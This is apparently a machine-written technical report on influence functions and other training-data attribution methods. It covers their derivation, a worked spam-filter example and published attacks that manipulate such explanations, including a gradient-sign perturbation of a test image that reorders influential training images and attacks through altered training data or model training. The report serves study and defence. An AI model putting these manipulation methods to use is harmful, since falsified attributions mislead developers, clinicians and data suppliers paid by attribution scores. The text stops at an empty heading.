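# Adversarial attacks on influence functions and other explanations by training example

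## How influence functions explain a prediction through training examples

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted, an image classifier from labelled photographs, and a language model from text. One way to explain a prediction is to identify the examples that shaped it. Exemplar-based explanations name particular training examples, or prototypes that the model has learned. Training data attribution is the broader term for methods that score each training example by its effect on a model's output. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled data and trace errors, and some researchers want to use them to decide how much to pay data suppliers. Anyone who gains or loses by a score has a motive to manipulate it, and how easily they can do so depends on how the method computes the score.

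The best-known method, the influence function, comes from statistics. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians used it to check how much a fitted model depended on any one observation, in problems as small as 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning to explain predictions, and applied it to neural networks and to training sets of tens of thousands of examples.

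### From a missing example to a formula

Suppose someone wants to know how a training example zᵢ affected a model's prediction on a test example zₜ. Koh and Liang ask the counterfactual question of how the prediction would differ if zᵢ had been absent from the training set. Leave-one-out retraining answers this directly by removing zᵢ, training the model again, and comparing the loss on zₜ (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) before and after. Doing this for all n training examples takes n extra training runs, which is infeasible for a large model. The influence function estimates the same change from the already trained model.

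Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z when the model has parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ).

We call that minimum θ₀. If we give zᵢ a little extra weight ε, θ(ε) denotes the parameters that minimise R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ), so θ(0) = θ₀. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the share of zᵢ in the average, which amounts to deleting it. The effect of deletion therefore follows from how θ(ε) changes as ε moves away from zero.

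At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in every parameter direction, is zero. So θ(ε) satisfies

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Let Δ = θ(ε) − θ₀ be the shift in the parameters. Expanding the condition to first order around θ₀ gives

∇R(θ₀) + ε gᵢ + (H + ε Hᵢ) Δ ≈ 0.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on zᵢ at θ₀, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters), and Hᵢ is the corresponding matrix for zᵢ alone. The first term vanishes because θ₀ minimises R. The product ε Hᵢ Δ is of order ε², since Δ itself shrinks in proportion to ε, and a first-order calculation drops it. That leaves H Δ ≈ −ε gᵢ, or

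Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ gᵢ.

The last step is the chain rule. If gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, the test loss changes with ε at the rate

I(zᵢ, zₜ) = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

This number is the influence of zᵢ on zₜ. Since deletion means ε = −1/n, removing zᵢ changes the test loss by about −I/n. A positive I means the example is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the test loss and removing it lowers the loss. Helpful examples have a negative I. Koh and Liang use this sign convention, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, and the rest of this report follows it. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so helpful examples get high scores.

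The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature of the training loss, which a plain comparison of gradients ignores. H measures how steeply the loss bends in a given parameter direction. Removing one training example moves the parameters little in directions where the loss bends steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, but it can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The formula is also convenient to compute, because one can work out the vector H⁻¹gₜ once for the test example and then take its dot product with each training gradient.

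The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, θ₀ is a strict local minimum, and H is invertible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive the same formula from the implicit function theorem. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that near ε = 0 exactly one smooth path θ(ε) starts at θ₀, with slope −H⁻¹gᵢ. Koh and Liang tested a case where the first assumption fails, a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example. When they replaced the corner with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.95.

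Deep neural networks routinely break the other two assumptions. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out, H can be singular, in which case there is no unique response to the extra weight. To ensure that an inverse exists, people add a small damping constant to the diagonal of H or replace H with an approximation.

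### The closed form for logistic regression

For one common model the formula becomes explicit. Binary logistic regression gives an input x the label +1 with probability σ(θᵀx), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the label −1 otherwise. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y θᵀx)), its gradient is −σ(−y θᵀx) y x, and the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σⱼ σ(θᵀxⱼ) σ(−θᵀxⱼ) xⱼ xⱼᵀ.

Putting these into the influence formula gives

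I(zᵢ, zₜ) = −yₜ yᵢ · σ(−yₜ θᵀxₜ) · σ(−yᵢ θᵀxᵢ) · xₜᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ.

The factor σ(−yᵢ θᵀxᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled items tend to score high. The factor σ(−yₜ θᵀxₜ) is positive and the same for every training example, so it rescales the scores without changing their order. The label yₜ can only flip the sign of all the scores together. For a given model, the test example therefore affects the ranking only through the vector xₜᵀH⁻¹ and the sign of yₜ.

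The closed form also applies to some neural networks. If a developer freezes every layer except the last and trains that last layer as a classifier, the result is logistic regression, with x as the vector of features that the frozen layers compute. Much of the research on attacking influence functions uses this arrangement because the formula is close to exact there and H is small enough to handle.

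Koh and Liang tested what each factor contributes, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Without the training-loss factor, many examples that should have scored near zero appeared influential. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other one harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

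### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter looks at two words, one rare and one common. The training set has 33 emails. Of the three that contain the rare word, two are spam (+1) and one is not (−1). Of the thirty that contain the common word, twenty are spam and ten are not. No email contains both words, and the model has one parameter per word and no constant term. Training sets both parameters to ln 2, or about 0.69, so either word alone gives a spam probability of 2/3, which matches the fraction of training emails with that word that are spam.

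A test email arrives that contains both words and is in fact spam. The model gives it a spam probability of 4/5, for a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223. Its gradient is −1/5 in each of the two directions. The Hessian is diagonal, with 2/99 for the rare word and 20/99 for the common one, so its inverse has the entries 49.5 and 4.95. For a spam email with the rare word, whose gradient is −1/3 in the first direction, the influence is

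I = −(1/5)(1/3)(49.5) = −3.3,

and removing the email should raise the test loss by 3.3/33 = 0.10. Retraining takes only a moment in a model this small, so the estimates can be set beside the truth.

| Training email to remove | Influence I | Estimated change in test loss (−I/n) | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, spam | −3.3 | +0.100 | +0.182 |
| Rare word, not spam | +6.6 | −0.200 | approaches −0.223 |
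| Common word, spam | −0.33 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Common word, not spam | +0.66 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

A spam email with the rare word and one with the common word have gradients of the same length, but their scores differ by a factor of ten. This difference comes entirely from curvature, since three emails constrain the rare word's parameter and thirty constrain the common word's. The non-spam emails score twice as high as the spam emails with the same word because the model fits them worse.

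The estimates are accurate for the common word but rough for the rare word, because deleting one of three emails is a large change in weight. In the second row, the assumptions fail completely. Deleting the only non-spam email with the rare word leaves only spam emails with that word, so the best value of the first parameter is infinite and retraining has no minimum. The estimates still rank the four kinds of email correctly. Users of these methods mostly want this ranking, and attackers try to change it.

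### How the estimates compared with retraining

Koh and Liang made the same comparison at full size. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST images, picked a test image that the model got wrong, and retrained without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. Predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and needed a damping constant of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. For this network, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh, which is an easier test for a method that relies only on the neighbourhood of θ₀. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) later confirmed the good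 match for logistic regression but found a poor one for many neural networks.

Koh and Liang also showed that the scores can help find problems in training data. They built a model of hospital readmission from about 20,000 patients and left only four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. For one such child, those four training cases were by far the most influential, each with a score 30 to 40 times that of the next example. The cause was not apparent from the learned parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. In a second experiment, they flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails and ranked the emails by self-influence, the score of an example for its own prediction. Checking emails in that order repaired the data faster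 than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

### Other ways to score training examples

Several other methods answer the same question or a close relative of it.

The gradient dot product drops the Hessian and scores each training example by gₜᵀgᵢ. TracIn, a variant, sums such products over checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate (the step size) at that checkpoint.

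*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a linear model whose input features are the gradients of the network's output, compressed with a random projection. It compares test and training features after rescaling them by the inverse of their covariance, and averages the results over several trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) showed that the linear approximation and the projection can both introduce large errors, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples by true leave-one-out effect. It does separate examples with a very large effect from those with a small one.

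*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, a method that computes influence functions in a small subspace. It projects the signals that pass forward and backward through each layer, so it doesn't need to form the full gradient. This made the calculation feasible for a language model with eight billion parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

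*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposes Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution to performance over all possible subsets of the other data. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing the example from the full training set. If two identical examples are important, removing either one changes little, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. Data Shapley also includes each one's contribution to subsets that lack the other.

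### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Measuring how much an explanation has changed requires comparing two rankings of the same training examples. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used two measures that have since become common. The first, Spearman's rank correlation, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. For n examples without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places an example has moved. The second, top-k overlap, counts how many of the k highest-ranked examples stay in the top k.

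Rank correlation and top-k overlap can disagree. If the first and second of five examples trade places, the rank correlation is still 0.9, but the top-1 overlap is zero, and a user who sees only the top example gets an entirely different explanation. Shuffling thousands of examples with negligible scores sharply lowers the rank correlation without changing anything a user would look at.

Neither measure shows whether a ranking was right in the first place. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test this. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output on the test example. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many test examples.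 Park and colleagues' experiments used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, with five models trained on each to average out the randomness of training.

A method can do well on accuracy and badly on stability, or the reverse. For example, scores that ignored the test input would overlap perfectly however the input changed, but they would not explain the prediction.

### What an attacker can change

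A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker can target these explanations by changing any of three things, each of which enters the formula −gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ at a different place.

An attacker who controls the test input changes only gₜ. Ghorbani and colleagues studied an attack of this kind, in which the model's weights stay fixed and the attacker alters the test image to make the list of influential training images as different as possible. The alteration must be too small to see and must leave the predicted label unchanged.

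An attacker who controls training data can change more of the influence calculation. Altering zᵢ changes gᵢ immediately and, after retraining, also changes θ₀ and H, and therefore the scores of all the other training examples. Koh and Liang used the influence formula to design such changes, though they targeted the prediction rather than the explanation. They attacked 591 test images separately in a classifier of dogs and fish, and an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of them. Altering ten training images per target flipped all but one. A data supplier who wants credit instead needs to raise a score without spoiling the model. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), the literature has rarely considered such participants.

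The third point of attack is the model. Changing its parameters changes gₜ, H and the gᵢ of every training example. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) demonstrated attacks on influence scores for logistic regression on the features of an image network. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) consider a company that owes authors money in proportion to attribution scores. An independent party computes the scores honestly, using authentic data and the model the company actually uses, so the company can change the scores only through how it continues to train that model.

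However, a changed explanation does not prove that an attack succeeded. In the spam example, suppose the sender deletes the rare word from the test email. The filter still predicts spam, now with probability 2/3, and the influence of all three rare-word emails drops to zero. The new explanation is correct, because removing any of those emails would no longer affect this prediction. Similarly, an author's score correctly falls if a company drops the author's book from the training set or makes its model stop writing in the manner of that book. Keating and colleagues exclude both cases by counting a fall in the score as an attack only if the company continues to benefit from the author's work.

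In the opposite case, the score changes but the real effect of removing the example does not. The estimate has then become wrong, and only a comparison with retraining, before and after the change, can show this. Even then, a mismatch needs careful interpretation. Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining in neural networks to differences in what was being estimated, such as whether retraining starts from scratch or from the existing parameters, and only a small part to calculation errors.

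## Small changes to the test image

Anyone who submits an input to a model controls the test example. For instance, someone who handles a patient's scan before it reaches a diagnostic model can alter the file, though they usually can't change the training data or the weights. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a small change to the test image can replace most of the training examples that influence functions rank highest. They presented the work at a workshop in 2017 and published the full version in 2019. Most of the paper is about saliency maps, which explain a prediction by scoring the input's pixels, but its shorter section on influence functions is still the main evidence on this kind of attack.

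### How the attack works

Let I(xₜ) be the list of influence scores of all training examples for a test image xₜ. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with one number per pixel, that solves this problem:

maximise D(I(xₜ), I(xₜ + δ))

subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j, and the same predicted label for xₜ and xₜ + δ.

D measures how much two explanations differ, for example by counting how many of the original top k examples drop out. The weights stay fixed. The bound ε applies to each pixel separately, so no pixel can change by more than ε, though all of them can change at once. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 is about 3% of the range.

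A count of dropped examples jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues instead chose a smooth target, the summed influence of the three training images that ranked highest for the original test image:

F(xₜ) = I(z₍₁₎, xₜ) + I(z₍₂₎, xₜ) + I(z₍₃₎, xₜ).

Only gₜ depends on the test image. Write M for the matrix ∇ₓ∇θL(zₜ, θ₀), whose entries measure how each component of gₜ changes as each pixel changes. To first order, a perturbation δ changes gₜ by Mδ, so it changes F by uᵀδ, where

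u = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ (g₍₁₎ + g₍₂₎ + g₍₃₎).

Helpful examples have a negative I, so the attacker weakens them by pushing F up. The change uᵀδ is a sum with one term uⱼδⱼ per pixel, and each term is largest when δⱼ has the size ε and the sign of uⱼ. The best single step is therefore

δ = ε sign(u) = −ε sign(Mᵀ H⁻¹ (g₍₁₎ + g₍₂₎ + g₍₃₎)),

which raises F by about ε Σⱼ|uⱼ|. (The paper's main text and its footnote give this step opposite signs. The footnote matches the version here, which weakens helpful examples.)

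This step is optimal only for the linear approximation, and it doesn't enforce the label constraint, so the attacker has to check the label afterwards. It is also a single step, whereas the attacks on saliency maps in the same paper took 300 small steps and kept the best result. Repeating the influence step might do more damage, so the published numbers are probably not the worst case.

However, to compute δ the attacker needs the network's weights, the Hessian and the gradients of three training images. Someone inside the company would have all of these, and so would an outsider if the model and its training set were public, but a patient normally would not.

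### The experiment with roses and sunflowers

Ghorbani and colleagues followed Koh and Liang's setup. They took InceptionNet v3, an image classifier pre-trained on the large ImageNet collection, and froze every layer except the last. They trained that layer on 1,000 images to distinguish roses from sunflowers, reaching a validation accuracy of 97.5%. They chose flower images that had not been used in pre-training.

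The influence scores depend only on the last layer's parameters, so the researchers could compute the attack exactly for the input to that layer. They then used back-propagation, which passes gradients backwards through a network, to find the matching change in the pixels. They attacked 200 test images and compared the results with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by ε.

At ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise had much less effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.8 even at ε of about 10. According to the workshop version by Ghorbani and colleagues, it generally did not affect the most influential images, so it mostly reshuffled examples further down the list.

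One of the test images showed a sunflower. Before the attack, the top three training images were sunflowers and yellow petals that resembled it. Afterwards they were pink and red roses, although the network was even more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

The workshop version has two more examples, both of roses. In one, the attack almost exactly reversed the ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.98, while the network's confidence fell only from 99.5% to 98.1%. In the other, the rank correlation fell to 0.17 and the confidence rose from 97.5% to 99.9%. The scores of the three training images shown were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.8 for the original image and 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05 for the altered one.

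Much of that last drop comes from the factor σ(−yₜθᵀxₜ), which all the scores share. It fell from 2.5% to about 0.1%, which alone shrank the scores roughly 25-fold. A shared factor can't change the order of the scores, so the low rank correlation must have another cause. A plot of raw scores before and after an attack mixes the shrinkage with the reordering, which is a good reason to prefer rank-based measures.

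The evidence is narrow because it comes from one network, one pair of classes and one trained layer. For the attacks on influence functions, the paper reports that the label stayed the same for the images it displays, but not how many of all 200 images kept their label.

### Three second derivatives

Discussions of fragile explanations often blame "the Hessian" or "curvature", but three different second derivatives are involved.

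| Second derivative | What varies | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| ∇ₓ²S, of the class score | The input, twice | How fast a saliency map changes as the image changes |
| H = ∇θ²R, of the training loss | The parameters, twice | How far the parameters move when a training example gains weight |
| M = ∇ₓ∇θL, of the loss on the test example | The input once, the parameters once | How fast gₜ changes as the image changes |

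The attack on influence functions depends on M. The formula also includes the Hessian H, but H stays the same because it does not depend on the test image. Only the attack on saliency maps depends on ∇ₓ²S.

A linear score separates the first derivative from the third. Suppose the spam filter from the earlier example accepts fractional values for each word, and compare two test emails that are both spam. The first has a value of 0.2 for the rare word and 1 for the common word, and the second has 0.05 and 1. The filter gives them spam probabilities of 0.70 and 0.67. Its score is θᵀx, whose gradient in x is simply θ, so both emails get the same saliency map and ∇ₓ²S is zero everywhere. The influence scores still change places:

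| Training email | Influence for the first test email | Influence for the second test email |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word, spam | −1.00 | −0.27 |
| Common word, spam | −0.50 | −0.54 |

The most helpful training email used to contain the rare word, and now it is one that contains the common word. So a model's saliency maps can be perfectly stable even when the rankings of its training examples are not.

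*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes work that links fragile saliency maps to curvature in the input space, and lists remedies such as smoother activation functions and penalties on that curvature. These remedies target ∇ₓ²S. They may also reduce M, but the spam example shows that this isn't guaranteed. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) matches published defences with the attacks they might stop. None of the defences it pairs with the work of Ghorbani and colleagues is for influence functions.

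The mixed derivative was not new in 2017. Koh and Liang had used the same kind of matrix, evaluated at a training example, to work out how a change to a training image would affect a test loss:

−gₜᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇θL(zᵢ, θ₀).

The formulas are mirror images, but a changed test image affects only one explanation and needs no retraining to take effect.

### Whether fragility grows with the number of pixels

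Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to high dimensionality, meaning the large number of pixels. For influence functions they argue from a model with a single unit, whose output is g(wᵀx). Here x has d inputs, w holds the weights, and g is a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid σ. With the loss |y − g(wᵀx)|, the gradient in the weights is, up to its sign,

J = g′(wᵀx) x.

J plays the part of gₜ. When the input changes by δ, their appendix gives the relative change in each component of J as

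wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx).

The lengths of w and x are assumed not to grow with the number of inputs, d, because developers normalise inputs and penalise large weights. If the attacker changes the image by δ = ε sign(w), then wᵀδ = ε Σⱼ|wⱼ|. For a weight vector of length 1 with entries of equal size, that sum is √d, so the effect is 10ε with 100 inputs and 100ε with 10,000. Ordinary attacks on predictions also combine many tiny changes in this way.

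However, the expression is the same for every component of J. If each component grows by the same fraction c, J becomes (1 + c)J, and each influence −JᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is also multiplied by 1 + c. This changes the size of the scores but not their ranking. So the argument, as written, doesn't explain the change in ranking found in the flower experiment.

The appendix leaves out a term. The input x appears twice in J, once inside g′ and once as a separate factor, so the product rule gives two contributions:

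change in J ≈ g″(wᵀx)(wᵀδ) x + g′(wᵀx) δ.

The relative change in component i is then

wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx) + δᵢ/xᵢ.

The added term δᵢ/xᵢ differs between components, so it changes the direction of J and can reorder the training examples. For this model, J after the change is exactly g′(wᵀ(x + δ)) times x + δ. If g is an increasing function, like the sigmoid, the first factor is positive and the same for every score, so the ranking depends on the altered input only through (x + δ)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, as in logistic regression.

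Under the paper's assumptions, the added term grows with the number of inputs, d. If x has length 1, a typical entry is about 1/√d, so δᵢ/xᵢ is about ε√d. But the perturbation also has length ε√d, so with enough pixels it is no longer small compared with the image, whose length is still 1. Real pixels keep the same range of values at any resolution, so δᵢ/xᵢ stays near ε/xᵢ however many pixels there are.

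It is possible to build a better version of the argument by choosing δ to change the ranking instead of the prediction. Let v = H⁻¹gᵢ, so that the part of the score that can affect the ranking is xᵀv. The attacker can change it by at most ε Σⱼ|vⱼ|. Suppose the entries of v have similar sizes and a typical pixel has the value p. The largest change, relative to the original xᵀv, is then

ε / (p |cos φ|),

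where φ is the angle between x and v. The number of pixels has cancelled out. It can still help the attacker indirectly, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with |cos φ| around 1/√d. In that case the ratio grows like √d again. Small Hessian eigenvalues help the attacker too, since H⁻¹ then tilts v towards directions in which the training images hardly vary.

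Dimension may well matter, but how much depends on the geometry of the particular model and data, and the experiments don't show how much. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the saliency maps of small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than those of larger ImageNet images, and they took this as evidence that dimension matters. But the two sets of images also went through different networks, which could also explain the difference. For influence functions, they tested only one network and one set of images.

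### Why the explanation can change while the label stays

In the one-unit model, the direction that most disturbs a saliency map, sign(w), is also the direction that most disturbs the prediction, so an attacker could not change one without changing the other. Ghorbani and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network and found that the two directions generally differ.

In real networks, they also measured the angle between the direction in which the loss changes fastest and the direction in which the influence of the top training image changes fastest, for each of the 200 flower images. The workshop version by Ghorbani and colleagues plots these angles on an axis from 75 to 105 degrees and describes the directions as "generally orthogonal". A small step in the second direction therefore barely changes the loss, so the label tends to stay the same.

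Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions would also meet at close to 90 degrees, so near-perpendicular angles are unsurprising in themselves. They show only that the two directions are not related strongly enough to protect the explanation. The angles were also measured between gradients, while the attack moves along the signs of a gradient, which is a somewhat different direction. The changes in confidence in the examples above show that the attack's steps do move the prediction a little.

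The angle explains the change in ranking better than the dimension argument does. In the flower classifier, both the loss and the common factor σ(−yₜθᵀxₜ) depend on the image only through the score θᵀxₜ, where xₜ is the features that the frozen layers compute. A small step that leaves the loss unchanged therefore also leaves the common factor unchanged. Any change in influence must then come from xₜᵀH⁻¹, the part that can reorder the training examples.

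### A fragile network or a fragile method

Ghorbani and colleagues write that if the saliency maps before and after an attack disagree, this is "fundamentally due to the network itself being fragile to such perturbations". They do not conclude that explanation methods are broken. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, so the map made after the attack correctly measures the sensitivity at the changed input. Baniecki and Biecek repeat the point in their survey and also apply it to the attack on influence functions.

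The reply is convincing for saliency maps built from simple gradients, because such a map is a derivative of the network and is correct by definition if computed properly. An influence score only estimates what retraining would show, so supporting the reply for influence scores requires comparing them with retraining before and after the attack, which Ghorbani and colleagues did not do.

The reply probably holds in their experiment anyway. The trained part of the flower classifier is a logistic regression, a type of model for which Koh and Liang found that influence scores closely matched retraining. The new ranking therefore probably reflects fairly well how retraining the last layer would change the loss on the altered image. If so, the instability comes from the frozen layers, which turn two nearly identical images into noticeably different features, and from H⁻¹, which magnifies some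 of those differences.

Two inputs can also get the same prediction but have different explanations. In the spam example, an email with only the rare word and an email with only the common word both get a spam probability of 2/3, but their correct explanations have nothing in common because different training emails determine the two parameters. The influence function depends on how the loss on an input would change if the parameters changed, and this can be quite different for two inputs with the same prediction.

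Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, studied a case where this can't happen, using networks whose outputs are unaffected by certain changes to the input. For instance, a text classifier that only counts words gives the same output when someone shuffles the words. This holds for any parameters, so the gradient gₜ is the same for both versions, and so are all the influence scores. The researchers proved that methods based on the loss, including influence functions, are always invariant in this setting. In their experiments on heart signals, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, text and images, these methods were consistently invariant, but some methods that compare a network's internal representations were not.

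This partly supports the reply, since it means that influence functions don't add instability of their own when the network treats two inputs as exactly equivalent. The adversarial flower images don't meet that condition. They share a label with the originals, but the confidence differs, and nothing guarantees equal outputs at other parameter values. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against extending the result to networks that are only approximately invariant. When they relaxed the invariance slightly, some explanations became much less stable, especially those from feature-importance methods.

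Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't help the user much. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a clinician who looks at a pathology image and its explanation. If a second image looks the same and gets the same diagnosis, but the explanation is entirely different, the clinician can't tell which explanation to act on. Someone who wanted to hide a link between a prediction and certain training cases could use the new ranking whether or not it was mathematically accurate.

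### Attacks since 2017

Searches up to December 2026 found no published attack that alters only the test input and targets TRAK, the newer influence estimators or training data attribution for language models. The flower experiment is still the standard reference, and it appears to be the only one for influence functions.

Later work on altered inputs targeted other kinds of explanation. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) lists several such attacks, nearly all on feature-importance explanations and one on a classifier that explains itself through prototypes. The only attack on influence functions it mentions is the one by Ghorbani and colleagues. The same is true of Baniecki and Biecek's survey of more than 50 papers. A more recent attack, *eXIAA* (2025), needs no access to the model's internals, but it also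 targets feature-importance explanations.

Meanwhile, research on attacking training data attribution moved to other parts of the system. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered the training data in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, and *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* altered the model. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites two studies in which the attacker is a data provider. The shift probably reflects financial incentives, since a supplier paid by attribution score gains from a higher score across many predictions, whereas a changed test image affects a single explanation.

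The lack of attacks on TRAK is weak evidence that it would resist them. Like influence functions, TRAK uses a gradient at the test example, which changes smoothly with the pixels in most networks. An attacker could therefore derive a similar one-step perturbation by replacing the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, with TRAK's inverse covariance. Averaging over several trained models might protect TRAK, because a perturbation designed for one model might not work on the rest. Baniecki and Biecek describe a related defence for saliency maps, in which averaging the maps from several methods protected the explanation from an attack on one of them. But an attacker who knew all of TRAK's models could target their average directly.

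Language models would need a different kind of attack. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't shift each one by a small ε and would have to search over misspellings, synonyms or changes in punctuation. Baniecki and Biecek report attacks of this sort on feature-importance explanations of text classifiers. It is also harder to say what should stay fixed when a model writes text. With a classifier, an attacker can check that the label stays the same, but even a small change to a prompt often changes the wording of a language model's answer. The attacker would need a rule for deciding when two answers are close enough that their explanations should match.

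## Disagreement with retraining when nobody attacks

Rankings of training examples change even without an attack. If a developer trains the same network twice on the same data from different random starting values, the rankings computed from the two copies may differ considerably. A change in ranking after a company retrains its model is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless one knows how much rankings vary between ordinary runs.

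The test-image attack doesn't have this problem, because the weights stay fixed. But if the original ranking already disagreed with retraining, the attacker has only replaced one wrong explanation with another. Judging the damage from any attack therefore requires knowing how accurate and repeatable the scores were beforehand.

### How Basu and colleagues tested the scores

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) started the debate about accuracy. Koh and Liang had shown that influence functions agreed well with retraining for one small convolutional network. Basu and colleagues tried larger networks and several datasets: Iris (measurements of 150 flowers), MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), and ImageNet (1.2 million training images).

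They obtained the ground truth by continuing to train from the optimum, as Koh and Liang had done for their convolutional network. On Iris, the original training took 60,000 steps, and continuing with one example removed took 7,500. This takes much less computation than starting again from random values, and in a check the two procedures gave similar parameters and correlations.

For most experiments, they chose the test example with the highest loss and the training examples with the highest influence scores. Both choices probably make influence functions look more accurate, since large effects are easier to distinguish from noise. When they instead took 100 MNIST training images from the 30th percentile of scores, agreement with retraining fell sharply. Choosing top-scoring training examples also tests only whether those examples matter, not whether the method misses others that matter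 more.

### Results from Iris to ImageNet

The Iris networks were small enough for the researchers to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay it was 0.508, and the Hessian was singular, so the researchers had to add damping. As they increased the width from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

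Agreement was also considerably worse with eight layers, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth. Basu and colleagues partly blame this growing curvature for the disagreement. Replacing the exact Hessian with the usual approximation made the results only slightly worse, so the approximation was not the main cause.

They compared several standard image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table lists the networks roughly from small to large and gives the rank correlations between estimated influence and the effect of retraining, for the highest-loss test image and its 40 top-ranked training images.

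| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls steadily as the networks get larger. Weight decay does not reliably improve agreement, since VGG13 and ResNet-18 showed higher agreement without it on CIFAR-10. Agreement also depends on the test image. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the correlation was 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for one with a median loss.

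Each value in the table comes from one test image and 40 training images. With 40 pairs, unrelated rankings can easily have correlations anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.3, so many of the smaller values are indistinguishable from zero or from each other. The table is therefore better evidence of the broad decline than of a difference between any two networks.

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues tested two images and the 50 top-ranked training images for each. The correlations between influence scores and retraining results were all below 0.15, but the retraining results were noisy. When they trained the network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. A shift shared by all 50 retrained models would not affect the correlation, but the results also varied a lot between retrained models.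 The low correlations therefore can't show whether the influence scores were wrong. Basu and colleagues doubted that removing one image in 1.2 million could measurably change the model, and suggested removing groups instead.

### Whether the test procedure is to blame

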